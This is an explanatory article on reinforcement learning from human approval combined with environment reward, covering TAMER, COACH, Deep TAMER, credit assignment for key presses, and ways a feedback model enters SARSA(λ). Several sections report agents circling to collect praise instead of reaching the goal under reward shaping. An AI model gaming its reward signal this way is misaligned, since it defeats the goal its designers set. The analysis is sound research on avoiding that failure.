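# Learning from human approval and environment reward together: the feedback model and how its influence is scheduled

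## Two sources of information: environment reward and human approval

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the task returns after each action, and someone has to write the rule that produces it, such as one point for winning a game or minus one for every second a robot spends away from its charging station. A person watching the agent can supply a second number by pressing one key when it acts sensibly and another when it acts foolishly. Since about 2000, researchers have built agents that learn from such approval, some from approval alone and others from approval together with the task's reward.

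Environment reward is a number from the task, and an approval signal is a number a human trainer gives by pressing a key. The two can disagree. A patient trainer can steer an agent towards good behaviour within minutes, but can also be wrong or too easily satisfied, and an agent that treats every key press as final inherits those errors. Most work on combining the two signals tries to get the speed of approval without giving up the accuracy of the reward.

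### The learning problem and a small example

A task is usually described formally as a Markov decision process (MDP), which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards after a given moment, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps after the first counts for 81 per cent as much. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. Action values are optimal if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. An agent that knew the optimal values would only have to take the highest-valued action in each state.

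A corridor with two cells shows this. From left to right, it consists of cell 1, cell 2 and the goal. The agent can move left or right, and moving left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). Every other move gives a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Cell and action | Leads to | Environment reward | Optimal action value |
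| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, left | cell 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 1, right | cell 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2, left | cell 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 2, right | goal | 1 | 1 |

Working backwards from the goal gives the values in the last column. Moving right in cell 2 gives a reward of 1 immediately. Moving right in cell 1 gives no reward but takes the agent to cell 2, where the best action is worth 1, so after one step of discounting the move is worth 0.9. Moving left in either cell leaves the agent in cell 1, where the best action is worth 0.9, so the move is worth 0.81. Moving right is therefore worth 0.09 more than moving left in cell 1 and 0.19 more in cell 2, which are small margins for a task this simple.

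An agent has to estimate these values from experience. SARSA, the algorithm in the main experiments on combining the two signals, gets its name from the five things it uses: a state, an action, a reward, the next state and the next action. After each step it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where α is a step size and the bracket is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) gives the same rule for an agent that computes Q as a weighted sum of features instead of looking it up in a table. Larger tasks need something of that sort, since no table can hold an entry for every position and speed of a car.

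The agent also has to try actions that look bad, in case its estimates are wrong. Under ε-greedy exploration, it takes a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. SARSA's estimates include the return lost to random actions, so with ε fixed at 0.1, the corridor's 0.9 settles at about 0.89 and each 0.81 at about 0.80. The estimates reach the optimal values only if ε shrinks towards zero.

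If every estimate starts at 0 and the agent starts in cell 1, breaking ties at random, it needs six moves on average to reach the goal. Until then, every temporal-difference error is zero and the agent learns nothing. In a corridor of ten cells, the same random walk takes 110 moves on average. With α = 0.5, the first success raises Q(2, right) to 0.5 and leaves every other estimate at 0. Some of that value reaches cell 1 only in the next episode, when Q(1, right) rises to 0.225. A variant called SARSA(λ) speeds this up by spreading each error over recently visited states and actions, but its errors are also zero until the first reward arrives.

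### What each signal carries

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, use chess to make the same point about environment reward. A typical formulation gives a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, so a brilliant opening move and a blunder both earn 0. The signal is sparse because rewards that distinguish good play from bad are rare, and delayed because they come only at the end of the game. Yet it is flawless by definition, since the reward and the transition probabilities together determine which policies are optimal. This holds only for the task as specified, which may not be the task the designer wanted.

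Human approval is nearly the opposite. When the agent moves right in cell 1 of the corridor, the goal is still a step away and the environment reward is 0, but the trainer can approve the move straight away because they already know where it leads. The only delay is the time it takes to judge the move and press the key. Knox and Stone add that a trainer may still press the keys rarely, but they claim that each press separates good behaviour from bad.

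An approval signal is therefore more like a noisy action value than a reward, as Knox and Stone (2012) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*. Their method TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) relies on this interpretation. It fits a feedback model, Ĥ, that predicts the trainer's approval for each action in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The agent does not add up future approval, because the trainer has already taken the future into account, and it ignores the environment reward.

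Other researchers interpret the same key presses differently. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), compares TAMER with COACH, a method that takes approval to mean that an action was better than what the agent usually does. Under that interpretation, trainers should give less praise as the agent improves, even when its actions stay good. The survey also reports a test with simulated feedback, in which these algorithms converged or failed to converge depending on whether the feedback matched the kind they assumed. Treating approval as similar to an action value is therefore a working assumption about trainers, and some trainers will not fit it.

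A practical advantage of approval, however it is interpreted, is that the trainer only has to judge how well the task is done, not perform it. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent trained with a neural-network version of TAMER became better at the task than its human trainers.

The weakness of human approval is that people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. If the trainer in the corridor mistakes the goal for a hazard and disapproves whenever the agent moves right from cell 2, a TAMER agent that learns this feedback well will turn back every time and never reach the goal. A SARSA agent that keeps exploring will eventually find that the move is worth 1 and turning back is worth 0.81. Low standards are a subtler problem, because a trainer who approves of a decent policy gives the agent no reason to look for a better one.

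### Nineteen trainers and a car on a hill

An early comparison of the two kinds of learning fits this picture fairly well. For *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), Knox and Stone had nineteen people train agents on Mountain Car, a standard test problem. A car starts between two steep hills and has to reach the top of one, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must rock back and forth to build up speed. The agent receives a reward of −1 at each time step, so the total reward measures how quickly the car gets there.

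The trainers had one key for approval and one for disapproval. They knew the goal was to get the car up the hill as fast as possible, but knew nothing about the learning algorithm. Actions came about every 150 milliseconds, too fast to judge individually. Each person trained three agents for twenty episodes each, and the researchers discarded the first agent as practice. For comparison, the researchers ran two SARSA(λ) agents that learned from the environment reward alone, one tuned for the best total reward after 3 episodes and the other after 20.

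On average, the TAMER agents beat the 3-episode SARSA agent throughout. They beat the 20-episode agent for the first five episodes and performed about equally well after that. They also collected more total reward over the twenty episodes than either SARSA agent. Performance varied a good deal by trainer. Agents from the best five trainers outperformed both SARSA agents throughout, while agents from the worst five did somewhat worse than the 20-episode agent. Programming skill did not seem to matter, since the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better, though four people are too few to be sure.

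If anything, the comparison favors SARSA, because its learning curve leaves out the experience from the fifty or more rounds of trial runs used to tune its settings.

Over twenty episodes, the SARSA agent narrows the gap with the TAMER agents. Knox and Stone report that with longer training, many autonomous agents (those that learn from environment reward alone) passed the TAMER agents, whose performance had levelled off. How soon this happens depends on the trainer and on whether one measures reward per episode or total reward. Over 500 episodes, the fixed policy learned from the best of the nineteen trainers still collected more total reward than SARSA(λ) alone, because the total includes the low rewards SARSA(λ) received before it improved.

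The gap is far wider in Tetris, which Knox and Stone tested with nine trainers. TAMER agents were clearing about 66 lines a game by their third game. The best autonomous methods in the literature had learned almost nothing after a hundred games, but cleared hundreds of thousands of lines a game after several thousand games. Those methods search over whole policies, whereas SARSA(λ), in Knox and Stone's own attempts, reached only about 30 lines a game after hundreds of games, so environment reward does not lead to better long-run performance with every algorithm. TAMER levelled off partly because most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could train the agent to play any better.

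### Guidance without an objective

A designer who has both signals would like an agent that performs like a TAMER agent early in training and like an autonomous learner later. TAMER+RL is a family of methods that pursue this aim by using a TAMER feedback model to assist an agent that learns from environment reward. Knox and Stone write that in all of these methods, only the environment reward specifies optimal behaviour, and the feedback model "provides guidance but not an objective".

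In the corridor, that means approval may lead the agent to try moving right sooner and may spare it some of the 110 aimless moves in the ten-cell version, but it must not make turning back in cell 2 the correct move. If the trainer is mistaken there, the agent should lose some time and then recover. Knox and Stone therefore require their methods to reduce the feedback model's influence, over time or with repeated visits to similar states, so that the set of optimal policies does not change.

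The division of labour only makes sense when a usable reward function exists. If there isn't one, it helps that TAMER doesn't use environment reward, because someone who cannot program can then decide what the agent should do. But when a reward function is available, ignoring it discards information that the trainer may not have. Knox and Stone expected approval to help most where an agent must explore for a long time before it receives an informative reward, where it can easily get stuck in mediocre solutions, or where the reward is noisy. The long corridor is an example of the first case. Mountain Car is easier because, although its reward is the same −1 at every step until the car reaches the top, an agent can at least learn which regions waste time.

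### Earlier agents that used approval as reward

Before TAMER, the obvious way to use approval was to give it to a reinforcement learning algorithm as the reward. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe a software agent that did this in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Every few minutes Cobot took one of nine actions, such as changing the subject, introducing two users to each other or starting a word game. Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish it. Some verbs that users already typed for fun also counted, at a lower weight, so a hug was a small reward and a spank a small punishment. Cobot had no other reward, so its entire task was to earn users' approval.

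Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, roughly one for every twenty actions. Most users soon lost interest, and 218 gave feedback twenty times or fewer. But the learning worked for the few with strong and steady preferences. The user who gave the most feedback, 594 times, liked a word game in which users chime in to agree with a slogan, and the policy Cobot learned for that user chose the game with probability 0.99.

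The average reward nevertheless fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues suggest that users' tastes drifted, so that what had amused them began to irritate them, and that once Cobot behaved as they wished, users saw no need to keep expressing approval. An algorithm that treats approval as reward cannot distinguish this silence from a decline in its own performance. The pattern also fits the interpretation of approval used in COACH better than the idea that each action has a fixed score.

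Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal's agent, Sophie, did have an environment reward. It learned a task in a simulated kitchen by Q-learning, a close relative of SARSA, and at each step it added the trainer's number to the environment's. This treats the two as amounts of the same thing, an assumption that Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. The people in the user study did not behave like a reward function. Their *Experiments in socially guided machine learning* reports that participants changed how they taught as they came to understand the learner, and used the reward channel for guidance as well as feedback. If a trainer gives a reward to encourage the next action, a learner that expects only feedback will credit it to the last one. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* project page, an agent designed around these habits learned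 more quickly.

Neither Cobot nor Sophie built a model of its trainers' feedback. Isbell and colleagues did have Cobot learn a separate policy for each user and act on a mixture of the policies of those present, which limited any one person's influence. Sophie learned from the sum of the trainer's feedback and the environment reward, so its designers had no separate model of the feedback to use after the trainer left, or to give less weight when the trainer was wrong.

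## Fitting a model of the trainer's feedback

TAMER learns its feedback model, Ĥ, by ordinary regression. The agent matches the trainer's key presses with the states it visited and the actions it took, then fits a function to this data. The function also predicts feedback for states the trainer never commented on.

### One pass through the loop

At each time step of Knox and Stone's algorithm, the agent adds up the trainer's presses since the previous step, counting approval as +1 and disapproval as −1. If the total, h, is not zero, the agent compares it with the model's prediction for the last action and adjusts the model to reduce the error. If h is zero, the agent does not update the model, because a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied. In either case, the agent then observes the new state, computes Ĥ for every available action and takes the action with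 the highest value.

This agent never explores at random. Knox and Stone found that random exploration was unnecessary in Tetris and Mountain Car, because each disapproval lowers the predicted feedback for an action until another action has a higher prediction and the agent tries that one. Random exploration becomes necessary when the trainer does not know about a good action or cannot judge it.

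The predictions do not have to match the trainer's numbers. They only have to put the actions in the right order within each state:

Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) exactly when H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂)

where H is the trainer's own standard, which the agent cannot observe. In cell 2 of the corridor, predictions of 0.3 for moving right and 0.1 for moving left would be enough to reach the goal.

The model needs the action as an input. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) report in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* that predicting approval from the state alone produced no appreciable learning. A state-only model needs a trainer who can rank all the states against one another and an agent that can predict which state each action leads to.

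### Spreading a press over recent actions

In Tetris the agent places less than one piece per second, so a press clearly refers to the latest placement. Mountain Car's actions, 150 milliseconds apart, are over before the trainer can press a key, since people need at least 0.2 seconds to react. Knox and Stone assume that each press targets a single action and describe the trainer's delay with a probability density f. Each recent time step then receives a credit equal to the probability that it was the target. For a step that began u seconds before the press and ended v seconds before it,

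credit = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from v to u.

The credits for one press add up to 1. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone used a uniform density between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, which has a height of 2.5 per second. With those settings, suppose the agent takes four actions, A to D, and the trainer presses the approval key just as D ends.

| Action | Seconds before the press | Time inside the 0.2–0.6 s window | Credit |
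| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 to 0.45 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| B | 0.45 to 0.30 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| C | 0.30 to 0.15 | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| D | 0.15 to 0 | 0 s | 0 |

In the 2009 algorithm, one press leads to one update. The agent multiplies the features of each step by its credit, adds them up into a single vector x̄, and corrects the model's weights w by

w ← w + α (h − w·x̄) x̄

The model therefore learns that A, B and C together earned one approval. Later versions train on the steps separately, in one of two ways.

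*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) creates one regression sample per time step. The label is the sum of all presses, each multiplied by the credit the step receives for it. The sample is created once the step is too old to receive more credit. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) instead creates a sample for every pairing of a press with a time step. The target is the full value of the press, and the credit only determines the sample's weight in the squared error.

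To see the difference, suppose that a second press follows 150 milliseconds after the first. It gives credits of 0.375 to B, 0.375 to C and 0.25 to D. If the four actions happen in unrelated states, so that the model can fit each one independently, it will settle on these predictions:

| Action | Two approvals, one label per step | Two approvals, one sample per pairing | Approval then disapproval, one label per step | Approval then disapproval, one sample per pairing |
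| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.375 | 1 | 0.375 | 1 |
| B | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.625 | 1 | −0.125 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.25 | 1 | −0.25 | −1 |

With summed labels, a trainer can express strong approval by pressing quickly, and an action that only might have been the target gets a small label. With one sample per pairing, the model ends up predicting the value of an average press. Pressing faster gets the prediction to that value sooner but does not raise the value, and A and D get extreme predictions from little evidence. Warnell and colleagues suggest that their method better reflects a trainer who is judging individual actions, but they did not test this separately from their other changes.

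Some evidence suggests that strength of approval is worth keeping. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues had 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum train TAMER agents to play a version of Super Mario. They later retrained agents on the recorded sessions, using either the full summed labels or only the sign of each label. Performance dropped partway through, and only the agents with the full labels recovered. The choice of label also affects the size of Ĥ's output, so an influence weight tuned for one kind will not suit the other.

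The delay density matters as much as the kind of sample. Knox, Fasel and Stone proposed a gamma distribution, a curve with an early peak and a long tail, because it resembled the distribution of people's response times in visual search experiments. But a trainer may wait to see how an action turns out. In the bowling video game that Warnell and colleagues used, trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall, 2 to 4 seconds after the throw. The gamma distribution, with a mean of about 0.56 seconds, assigns about 1 per cent of the credit to delays that long, while a uniform distribution from about 0.2 to 4 seconds assigns them about half. Agents trained with the uniform distribution did better in a small comparison of nine trainers with eight.

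The drawback of a wide window is that, at 20 time steps a second, it spreads every press over about 76 steps, most of them irrelevant. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, saw this problem when they trained Deep TAMER agents in Minecraft. Feedback on turning left spilled over onto turning right, and vice versa, and the agent got stuck alternating between the two.

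There is also no distribution of past delays that fits trainers who use feedback to steer the next action, as some of Sophie's trainers did. If an agent walks towards a cliff, disapproval is probably meant for the next few steps. Knox and colleagues cite the Sophie experiments, in which 15 of 18 people gave positive feedback about an empty bowl or tray that the agent was facing but had never handled.

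### Why the prediction resembles an action value

Knox, Stone and Breazeal describe a trainer's feedback as a "trivially delayed, full judgment" of behaviour. This judgment already reflects an action's expected consequences, so an agent that also added up later approval would count those consequences twice.

TAMER therefore uses a discount factor of 0 for approval. With γ = 0, the value of an action is just its immediate predicted approval, so a model of the feedback is already a table of action values, and ordinary supervised learning can fit it. The task still sets the discount factor for environment reward, which is 0.9 in the corridor.

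An action value in the corridor is measured in discounted environment reward, while Ĥ is measured in key presses, and one approval need not equal one point of reward. A trainer may also press more often in states they find interesting. Within a state, however, both quantities should rank the actions in the same order.

Knox and Stone point out that even researchers who treated approval as reward had discounted it heavily. Discount factors for programmed rewards are rarely below 0.9, but those for human feedback included 0.7 and 0.75. The highest, 0.99, was for an agent with 5-millisecond time steps, so approval one second ahead counted for only 13 per cent as much as immediate approval. Knox and Stone then varied the discount factor, γ, in a grid world of 30 cells, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Agents performed best at low values, and their performance collapsed as γ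 approached 1, because agents that looked far ahead could collect more praise by going round in circles than by reaching the goal.

When an agent ignores future feedback, however, the trainer has to teach every move, and the resulting model represents a route but not the reason for taking it. If someone blocks the path, the model gives a TAMER agent no indication that it should still try to reach the goal. Knox and Stone got good results with γ = 0.99 after changing the task so that reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start without ending the episode. Those agents learned more about where the goal was. For tasks that end at a goal, Knox and Stone recommend ignoring future feedback.

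### Choosing the learner

The model has to improve after every press, since the trainer is watching for an effect, and it has to generalise to states without feedback. Knox and Stone used linear models, which compute Ĥ as a weighted sum of features, and updated the weights by gradient descent. In Mountain Car the features were radial basis functions. Each function peaks at one combination of position and speed and falls off with distance from it, so approval in one state also raises the predictions for similar states. The wider the functions, the more a press changes the predictions for distant states.

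A nearest-neighbour model stores the labelled examples and predicts the average label of the most similar ones. It has no weights to fit and can learn from a single label, but it needs a sensible measure of similarity, and its memory use grows with training. If the designer keeps the distances to these examples, they also indicate whether the trainer has given feedback on anything close to the current state.

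For their Mario agents, Li and colleagues chose a model tree, which divides the states into groups and fits a small linear model to each. Most of their features were yes-or-no facts, such as whether an object was an enemy or a coin, and many were irrelevant at any given moment. In a preliminary test, with the first author as trainer, the TAMER agent reached 120 points in 12 episodes. A SARSA agent needed about 500 episodes for a similar score. A hierarchical version of SARSA needed about 50 and eventually reached 149, close to the optimum, so here too TAMER learned quickly but did not reach the best policy.

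The designer of any feedback model must decide how quickly old labels should lose their influence. Gradient descent with a constant step size automatically gives recent labels more weight. If the step size is 0.1 and each state-action pair has its own entry, a label keeps 12 per cent of its influence after twenty further updates to that entry. Knox and colleagues recommended this kind of learner because they expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved. Refitting the model with many passes through the whole training log removes most of this extra weight on recent labels.

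### Deep TAMER

Linear models need informative features, which raw images do not provide. In 2017, Deep TAMER replaced the linear model with a neural network, which Warnell and colleagues tested on the Atari game Bowling. Its input was the two latest screens, or 51,200 pixel values, far too many to learn about from a few hundred button presses. Before any human training, the researchers therefore trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on screens from random play. They kept and froze the compressing half, which reduced the two screens to 100 numbers. The trainer's feedback only had to adjust a small network on top of it, with two layers of 16 units and roughly 2,000 weights.

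The other main change was a replay buffer. The 2009 algorithm used each press once. Deep TAMER learned from each new press immediately, but also stored it with the time steps it might refer to, and sampled from the stored presses at random every ten steps. Trainers pressed a key about once every 25 steps, so the buffer provided two or three extra updates between presses. Because the buffer kept every press, early feedback continued to shape the model throughout the session.

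Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained an agent for fifteen. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after seven minutes and an expert player's score after fifteen. Six of the nine people trained an agent that played better than they did. Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms learned nothing useful in the same fifteen minutes, and published results show them failing at Bowling even after 50 to 100 million steps.

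Agents trained with the original TAMER also failed, but their linear model had to work directly from pixels. The comparison shows that the full method works, but it doesn't show how much the buffer or the new kind of sample contributed. Bowling also suits this kind of training because its reward is sparse and a spectator can easily tell a good throw from a bad one. In Minecraft, Arumugam and colleagues found that Deep TAMER needed many presses before its behaviour changed, and in some trials it permanently forgot what it had learned.

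### When approval depends on how the agent usually behaves

TAMER assumes that a trainer's feedback depends only on the state and the action. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption by having paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a goal in a grid as quickly as possible without crossing the green cells. The trainers rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from an electric shock and scolding to praise and treats.

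The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the third and last episode, it always took a safe but roundabout route. In the two earlier episodes, some people saw it walk straight through the green cells, some saw the same roundabout route, and others saw the shortest safe route. The ratings for the first step of the last episode were:

| Earlier behaviour | Change in the last episode | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
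| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through the green cells | improving | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Roundabout route | steady | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Shortest safe route | degrading | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

All three groups rated the same step from the same cell, but people who had earlier seen the dog perform worse tended to praise the step, while the others tended to punish it. The improving group differed significantly from each of the other two.

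MacGlashan and colleagues formalize the interpretation behind COACH by treating feedback as an advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of acting as the agent usually does. The change of sign fits this account well, but the other results fit less well. A dog that keeps taking the same route has an advantage of zero, but its trainers gave it −18.3. The degrading dog should have received the lowest ratings but did not. People who knew the shortest route seem to have compared the dog with that route as well as with its own past behavior.

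An example shows how this would affect a fixed model. Suppose three actions in some state have values of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and the agent's behaviour in other states stays the same. Early in training, the agent almost always takes the worst action. Later, it takes the best action nine times out of ten and the middle one otherwise, for an average value of 0.96.

| Action | Action value | Feedback early in training | Feedback late in training |
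| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst | 0.2 | 0 | −0.76 |
| Middling | 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.36 |
| Best | 1.0 | +0.8 | +0.04 |

Within each stage, the order of the actions is correct because the trainer compares all three with the same habits, so a model fitted to feedback from one stage would choose well. Mixing feedback from different stages can mislead the model. If the trainer rated the middling action +0.4 early on, but did not rate the best action until it had become routine, at +0.04, the model prefers the middling action. A trainer who is still present will punish that choice and correct the model, but after the trainer has gone, the mistake stays in Ĥ. One remedy is to compare only ratings given close together, as a later system called Pref-GUIDE does.

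MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure on a wheeled robot with a camera. They taught a TAMER agent to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid approvals, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. Shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then approved once, and the robot drove forward. The approval was smaller than the model had predicted, so the value of staying fell below that of moving.

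Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), avoids this by adjusting the policy directly instead of predicting feedback. It makes recent actions more likely after praise and less likely after blame, so even faint praise strengthens an action and silence changes nothing. If feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum. The robot learned all five test behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only three with TAMER. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately gave less praise as the robot improved, which is the style COACH is designed for. COACH also produces no feedback model that a reinforcement learner could use later.

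The simulations comparing TAMER with COACH are weaker evidence against TAMER than they appear. When feedback equalled the advantage, 29 per cent of TAMER runs did not improve in 100 episodes. But this simplified TAMER added each piece of feedback to a running total, whereas the real algorithm moves its prediction towards the feedback. When feedback depended only on the action, TAMER did slightly better than COACH.

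In 2009, Knox and colleagues, who designed TAMER, partly anticipated this objection. They compared a trainer to someone teaching a dog to touch a mark on a wall, who first praises the dog for approaching the wall and later only for touching the mark. They therefore favoured recent labels. This works for states the agent keeps revisiting while the trainer is still giving feedback, but not for states it no longer visits, which keep their early labels.

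It also helps that TAMER ignores silence. The predicted value of good behaviour does not fall if the trainer stops praising it altogether, although it does fall if the praise becomes fainter. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that trainers also get tired, so fewer presses late in training may not reflect a change in standards. When an agent also learns from environment reward, a stale Ĥ can mislead it only while the model still influences it.

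### More praise than blame

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, report that people lean towards positive feedback. In their later grid-world experiments, 86.6 per cent of trainers created at least one loop that would earn an agent more praise than blame each time round. A trainer can create such a loop without giving more praise than blame overall.

Other studies suggest that the balance depends on the task and the trainer. The museum visitors' feedback that Li and colleagues analysed contained 107,395 positive and 99,702 negative signals, so only 52 per cent was praise. Arumugam and colleagues found that when two of them trained agents to walk to a gold block in Minecraft, most of the feedback was negative and came early, while the agent was still making mistakes.

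Excess praise does little harm to TAMER if it raises the predictions for every action in a state by the same amount. But trainers can only praise what the agent does, and the predictions for untried actions usually start at 0. If the agent takes a mediocre action first and the trainer approves, that action will have the highest prediction. An agent that always picks the highest prediction will then repeat it until the trainer objects, which a generous trainer may never do. Ĥ then ranks a mediocre action above better ones that nobody has judged, and a reinforcement learner that relies on Ĥ will need to do some exploring of its own to find them.

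## Where the feedback model can enter the learning algorithm

Once the trainer has finished giving feedback, the feedback model Ĥ stops changing. An agent that then learns from environment reward can use Ĥ's predictions at several points in the learning algorithm. In 2010, Knox and Stone compared eight ways of doing this, all with SARSA(λ) as the learner.

They wanted techniques that a designer could add to any algorithm that learns action values, however it represents Q or Ĥ. They used the SARSA(λ) settings that had worked best without a trainer and did not retune them for each technique. This prevents extra tuning from making the new techniques look better than they are, but it may disadvantage any that change the model SARSA(λ) learns with.

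### Eight techniques

The table groups the techniques by the part of the algorithm they change. A prime marks a quantity that replaces the original, c is a constant, and arg max picks the action with the highest value. Knox and Stone later gave names to the four techniques that worked: reward shaping, Q augmentation, action biasing and control sharing. The other labels are only descriptions.

| Part changed | Technique | Formula |
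| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | Reward shaping | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) |
| Reward | State potential | R′(sₜ, a) = R(sₜ, a) + c [Φ(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁)], where Φ(s) is the highest Ĥ(s, a) in state s |
| Features | Extra feature | f′(s, a) = f(s, a) with Ĥ(s, a) added to the end of the list |
| Starting values | Initialisation | Q(s, a) ≈ cĤ(s, a) before learning begins |
| Value function | Q augmentation | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a), for choosing actions and for updating |
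| Action set | Extra action | A′ = A plus the action arg max Ĥ(s, a) |
| Choice of action | Action biasing | a = arg max [Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a)], for choosing actions only |
| Choice of action | Control sharing | a = arg max Ĥ(s, a) with probability min(β, 1); otherwise SARSA(λ) chooses |

Reward shaping adds a number to the environment reward, as Sophie did, but the number comes from the feedback model instead of the key presses, so it continues after the trainer leaves. The state-potential technique rewards the agent for moving to a state with higher predicted approval and penalizes it for moving to one with lower predicted approval. It depends only on the best action in each state, not on how the other actions compare.

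SARSA(λ) computes Q as a weighted sum of features, and it learns how much weight to give the extra feature. To initialise Q, Knox and Stone fitted it to a multiple of Ĥ at 100,000 randomly created state-action pairs, then let SARSA(λ) continue from there. The extra action performs whichever ordinary action the feedback model ranks highest, but the agent keeps a separate value for it, which starts at the same number in every state.

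Q augmentation adds the weighted model wherever the algorithm uses Q. The temporal-difference error becomes

r + γ [Q(s′, a′) + βĤ(s′, a′)] − [Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a)]

If the agent keeps Q in a table and β stays constant, this update moves the sum Q + βĤ towards the ordinary action values. Q therefore approaches the difference between those values and βĤ, gradually cancelling the trainer's contribution. The feedback model then affects the sum's initial value but not its final one, much as it does under initialisation.

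Action biasing and control sharing do not change the learning update, but they differ in how they use the strength of the feedback model's predictions. Under action biasing, Q determines the choice between two actions when the model rates them almost equally, and a large difference in Q can outweigh even a strong preference in the model. Control sharing uses only the model's top-rated action. Either the agent takes that action, and SARSA(λ) learns from the result as if it had chosen the action itself, or the agent selects an action without using the model.

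In the 2010 experiment, the weights for reward shaping and action biasing fell by 2 per cent after each episode, as did the probability for control sharing. Q augmentation kept a constant weight.

### One feedback model in the corridor

The corridor with two cells shows how much the point of entry matters. Suppose the trainer approves of moving right and says nothing about moving left, so that in both cells Ĥ is 0.5 for right and 0 for left. This model ranks the actions correctly everywhere. With β fixed at 1, an agent that has finished learning compares these numbers in cell 2:

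| Technique | Moving right | Moving left | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environment reward alone | 1 | 0.81 | right |
| Reward shaping | 1.5 | 2.37 | left |
| Q augmentation | 1 | 0.81 | right |
| Action biasing | 1.5 | 0.81 | right |

Under reward shaping, the agent turns back just before the goal. Finishing ends the episode with a reward of 1 from the task and 0.5 in predicted approval, or 1.5 in total. Turning back earns nothing at first, but it lets the agent earn 0.5 for moving right from cell 1 again, and it can repeat this forever. The first round trip is worth 0.45 and each later one is discounted by a further factor of 0.81, so the total is 0.45 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.37. Any constant weight above about 0.54 has this effect. Most trainers in Knox and Stone's grid world created the same kind of loop.

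Action biasing can fail too, but only where the model ranks actions wrongly. Suppose the trainer mistakes the goal for a hazard, so that in cell 2 Ĥ is 0.5 for left and 0 for right. If Q already holds the optimal values, the agent compares 0.81 + 0.5β for turning back with 1 for reaching the goal, and turns back as long as β is above 0.38. If β starts at 1 and falls by 2 per cent an episode, it drops below 0.38 after 48 episodes. The agent then goes right immediately, because the trainer's mistake never entered Q. An agent trained with reward shaping would still have to unlearn the approval stored in its estimates.

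### Mountain Car in 2010

Knox and Stone took two feedback models from the nineteen people who had trained Mountain Car agents the year before. Ranked by the total reward the resulting policy earned, one trainer was near the middle of the group and the other was the best. Both models gave predictions between −1 and 1. Each condition had at least 30 runs of 500 episodes. When a technique needed a constant or a starting weight, the researchers tried four to six powers of ten and reported the one with the highest total reward.

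They also ran every technique with both optimistic and pessimistic starting values for Q. The optimistic values were 0, higher than almost any real return in a task where each time step gives a reward of −1. The pessimistic values were about −120, because a good policy could reach the goal within roughly 120 steps from anywhere. They had tuned the other SARSA(λ) settings separately for each set of values.

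The techniques had to beat both SARSA(λ) alone and a TAMER agent with the same feedback model. Knox and Stone used SARSA(λ) with optimistic starting values as the baseline because it did better that way over 500 episodes. Nearly all the techniques did better with pessimistic values, and the table compares those results with SARSA(λ) alone.

| Technique | All 500 episodes | Last 100 episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
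| Action biasing | better, and the best of the eight | better, roughly tied for best |
| Control sharing | better, second best | better |
| Reward shaping | better | better |
| Q augmentation | better | better |
| Initialisation | not consistently better | better |
| State potential | little effect | better, but only slightly with one model |
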